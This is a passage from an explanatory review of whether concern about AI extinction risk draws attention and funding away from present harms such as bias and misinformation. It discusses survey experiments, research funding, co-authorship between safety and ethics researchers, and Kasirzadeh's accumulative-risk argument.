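| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
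| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The only sign of distraction is the 0.42-point drop in the second study. It was not quite statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level, and the larger third study did not reproduce it. The simple average of the second and third studies' results is a drop of about 0.16 points on a ten-point scale. In the first study, the headlines made people more worried about both kinds of harm, which fits the view in the blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*.

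However, five headlines are a much weaker influence than years of news coverage. Participants could also rate every risk highly, whereas a minister with time for one bill has to choose between them. The first two studies did ask people to rank risks, but the effect sizes in the article are all for ratings.

### Budgets, staff and legislative time

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, accepts that these experiments are evidence against a simple distraction effect on individuals, but adds that they do not settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulatory attention. Data on those is scarce, and no one seems to have published a comparison of spending on the two groups of harm over time.

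*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) cites a 2024 report that the Future of Life Institute received more than $600 million for work on existential risk from AI, a figure that often comes up in this debate. A donor worried about extinction might never have considered giving that money to research on biased hiring, so the funding may not have come at the expense of such research.

Budget shares can also mislead, because the share spent on a harm can fall while the amount rises. Suppose an agency spends £10 million a year on AI, all of it on discrimination. After a public alarm about extinction, its budget rises to £50 million, of which £12 million goes to discrimination. Discrimination's share has fallen from 100% to 24%, but spending on it has risen by a fifth. Even if that spending had fallen to £5 million, the fall alone would not show that the alarm caused the cut. The British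 institute dropped its work on bias when it turned to security, but it also expanded its research on emotional dependence and manipulation, so a shortage of staff for social questions does not explain the choice well.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to providing data on staff. It examined 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five leading AI companies and six American universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing before release, and gave less attention to problems that appear in use, such as bias. Competition for attention could explain this, but so could commercial incentives, because alignment research also makes chatbots better at following instructions.

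In American state politics, the evidence points the other way. *Regulating AI* (2026) compares reports from state AI committees with research on human-computer interaction. Misinformation came up in 44% of the committee reports. None of them discussed AI pursuing its own goals or conflicting with human ones, although 48% of the relevant research papers did. The paper calls these counts a rough proxy for attention, and three states have still passed laws on catastrophic AI risks. But Colorado weakened its discrimination law after an AI developer sued with the federal government's support, and neither the developer nor the government was campaigning about extinction.

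*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) questions whether talk of extinction caused the effects that critics attribute to it, such as drawing hype and investment into AI. Swoboda and colleagues think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment, which then made people worry about extinction. But they accept that technology executives could distract from current harms by resisting regulation while promising to regulate themselves.

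A before-and-after comparison could not easily separate these explanations. Leading scientists and executives published their best-known warning about extinction in May 2023, six months after ChatGPT's release. Any change in funding that year could be a response to either.

### How separate the researchers are

*AI Development for the Public Interest* (Andrus, Dean and colleagues, 2021) described three research communities, each concerned with a different danger. AI safety researchers worried about extinction, and fair machine learning researchers worried about inequality. Researchers in the third community, which the paper called human-in-the-loop autonomy, worried about accidents with systems such as robots and self-driving cars. The three communities had a lot in common but seldom exchanged ideas.

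However, extinction was a minor subject in the papers that *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched two large databases for papers that combined a term for AI with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", finishing on 1 November 2023. They found 2,666 papers this way and another 117 by tracing citations from 11 influential papers, then screened these down to 383.

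The largest group of papers dealt with noise and outliers, meaning messy or unusual data that makes a model fail. The next largest dealt with a lack of monitoring, which included privacy violations and models whose workings nobody can inspect. Undesirable behaviour, which includes the papers on superintelligent AI, was the smallest of the eight groups.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh left out most preprints as well as the online forums, which biases the sample against work on extinction. Their method probably undercounts social harms too, because they did not search for "fair" or "bias" and excluded papers specific to one application. A study of biased hiring software would have been included only if it used safety vocabulary and drew lessons beyond hiring. The review is therefore weak evidence about the balance between the two groups of harm, and most of the papers in it concern ordinary technical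 reliability.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied who works with whom. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 on safety or ethics. Of these, 2,874 contained only safety keywords, 2,959 only ethics keywords and 609 both. They also classified authors in the same way and mapped collaborations between those with at least two papers.

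They found that 83.1% of co-authorship links joined people in the same category. A chain of five or fewer links connected 16.9% of pairs made up of one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the category labels at random. The two communities are therefore somewhat further apart than chance would predict.

Their claim that a few people connect the two communities is less persuasive. The best-connected 1% of authors appeared on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers, but the figure was still 52.9% when the safety and ethics labels were shuffled. Most of the concentration therefore comes from the structure of the network as a whole, in which a few prolific people connect almost everyone. Also, 51% of the researchers mapped had used keywords from both fields, which is evidence against a deep schism.

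Separation does not imply competition, since two communities can ignore each other while both grow. The numbers of safety and ethics papers are nearly equal, which gives no sign that either field is drawing attention away from the other. But those numbers depend partly on the choice of conferences, and two of the three specialist ones focus on ethics. Roytburg and Miller propose joint conferences and shared tests, such as one that requires a model both to resist attempts to bypass its safeguards and to treat groups fairly.

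### How small harms could build into a catastrophe

Even if the two groups compete for money, preventing social harm might also make catastrophe less likely. Kasirzadeh (2024) explains how in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, which distinguishes a decisive route to existential catastrophe from an accumulative one. On the decisive route, one abrupt event wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. The usual example is a superintelligent system that is told to make paperclips and turns all the world's resources, including people, into paperclips. On the accumulative route, smaller disruptions gradually weaken institutions, markets and trust, until a shock that a healthier society would have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

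She illustrates the accumulative route with a thought experiment called MISTER, set in 2040. The name stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. Deepfakes have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Governments watch their citizens constantly, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-enabled cyberattack blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash and people riot, and years of disinformation make it harder to restore order. Governments preoccupied with their own crises cannot coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

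The evidence gets thinner towards the end of the chain.

| Link | Evidence so far | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation and surveillance weaken trust and open debate | Experiments on AI persuasion; interviews about self-censorship in Uganda and Zimbabwe | A measured effect on a whole society |
| Automation destabilises the economy | Early signs of falling demand for some entry-level creative work | Job losses anywhere near 40% |
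| An AI attack blacks out several power grids | Models have completed simulated attacks on industrial networks without defenders | A successful AI attack on a real grid |
| The failure spreads to other systems | Blackouts in North America and Europe in 2003; the worldwide disruption from COVID-19 | Evidence that AI makes such failures spread further |
| Distrust prevents recovery and conflicts grow | Plausible reasoning | A case in which AI-driven distrust had this effect |
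| Civilisation collapses for good | None | Any precedent for a collapse with no recovery |

The fourth link has the best support. Kasirzadeh cites research on the 2003 blackouts, in which local faults spread across whole regions, and on trading programs that set off chains of automatic responses. But societies can also repair such failures, as when engineers restored the power in 2003 and economies recovered from the worst of the pandemic.

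Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without humanity dying out or losing its long-term potential. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, so a local collapse can quickly become global. This is a reasonable point about how fast a collapse could spread, but it is less convincing about whether the collapse would be permanent, because the same connections let unaffected countries send food, engineers and spare parts.

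The estimated probability of a long chain also depends heavily on guesses about each link. If each of the six links had a 50% chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence would have about a 1.6% chance. At 80% per link, it would have about a 26% chance. Nobody has data that could distinguish these cases, and Kasirzadeh acknowledges that researchers still need better methods for estimating how such risks combine.

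In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) argue more modestly that present harms from AI can make other existential risks worse without causing a collapse themselves. For example, distrust might worsen a severe pandemic just by making people slower to accept a vaccine. This argument requires fewer causal steps, but they leave estimating the likelihoods to future research.

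### Which social harms count

A social harm is not a catastrophic risk just because it could possibly lead to catastrophe. With enough intermediate steps, someone could connect almost any harm to the end of civilisation, and the category would then exclude nothing. Some papers already apply the idea of accumulative risk broadly. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists mass unemployment among its accumulative risks. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) uses Kasirzadeh's distinction to argue that declining shared prosperity and impaired learning are "likely to have cascading dynamics leading to catastrophic transitions". "Likely" is a strong word here, because there is so little evidence for the later steps in that sequence. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) applies "accumulative" to risks that build up through repeated daily use, whether or not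 they could end in catastrophe.

Kasirzadeh limits her own claim to "critically significant" social risks and says in a footnote that not all social risks have existential implications. That answers the objection in principle, but she leaves the threshold for "critically significant" to later work, so governments cannot yet use her theory to decide which harms to include. She wants regulators to monitor different sectors and share warning signs, as financial regulators do when they look for risks to the whole banking system, and she hopes simulations will help identify the danger points.

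For now, it is sensible to ask whether a harm damages something that a society needs to recover from a shock. Widespread voice cloning could do this if people stopped believing real emergency broadcasts. A biased hiring filter would do it only if discrimination became so widespread that a large group lost faith in public institutions. A chatbot that encourages one person to self-harm may cause a death, but this has hardly any connection to societal collapse.

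This should worry anyone who hopes that Kasirzadeh's argument will protect work on discrimination. Funders who supported that work only because it might prevent a catastrophe would have a reason to stop if the link proved weak, even though the women whom the filter rejects would still have a good complaint.

### Sharing a cause and causing each other

Two harms can also be related without either causing the other. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that hate speech and bomb-making instructions may both come from a model's training data, but the hate speech does not produce the instructions. The table compares how different measures would affect the risk of catastrophe.

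| Measure | If the two harms share a cause | If the social harm helps cause the catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the original cause | Lowers the risk | Lowers the risk |
| Prevent only the social harm | Does nothing | Lowers the risk |
| Compensate the victims | Does nothing | May lower the risk, if it restores trust |

Developers can reduce both kinds of harm by removing hateful text and bomb-making instructions from the training data, because the harms share that source. Deleting only hateful replies before users see them is worthwhile, but the model can still explain how to build a bomb. Preventing a social harm helps prevent a catastrophe only when the social harm would help cause it.

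Whether addressing AI's present harms also reduces existential risk depends on the harm and the remedy. Better monitoring of AI agents could catch both a small fraud and the start of a serious loss of control, but adjusting a hiring filter's pass rates would do nothing about loss of control. People can miss this difference when they claim that solving today's problems will take care of tomorrow's. Noema's essay *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, which considers extinction by a rogue AI extremely unlikely, says that researchers can help to reduce existential risk by addressing "tangible and pressing challenges".

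Researchers can test whether one harm leads to another without waiting for a collapse. They could show some volunteers a series of fake emergency warnings, then run an evacuation drill and measure whether those volunteers respond more slowly than the others to the drill's instructions. A clear delay would support one link between misinformation and deaths in a disaster, but it wouldn't show how often such warnings circulate outside an experiment or whether the delay lasts.
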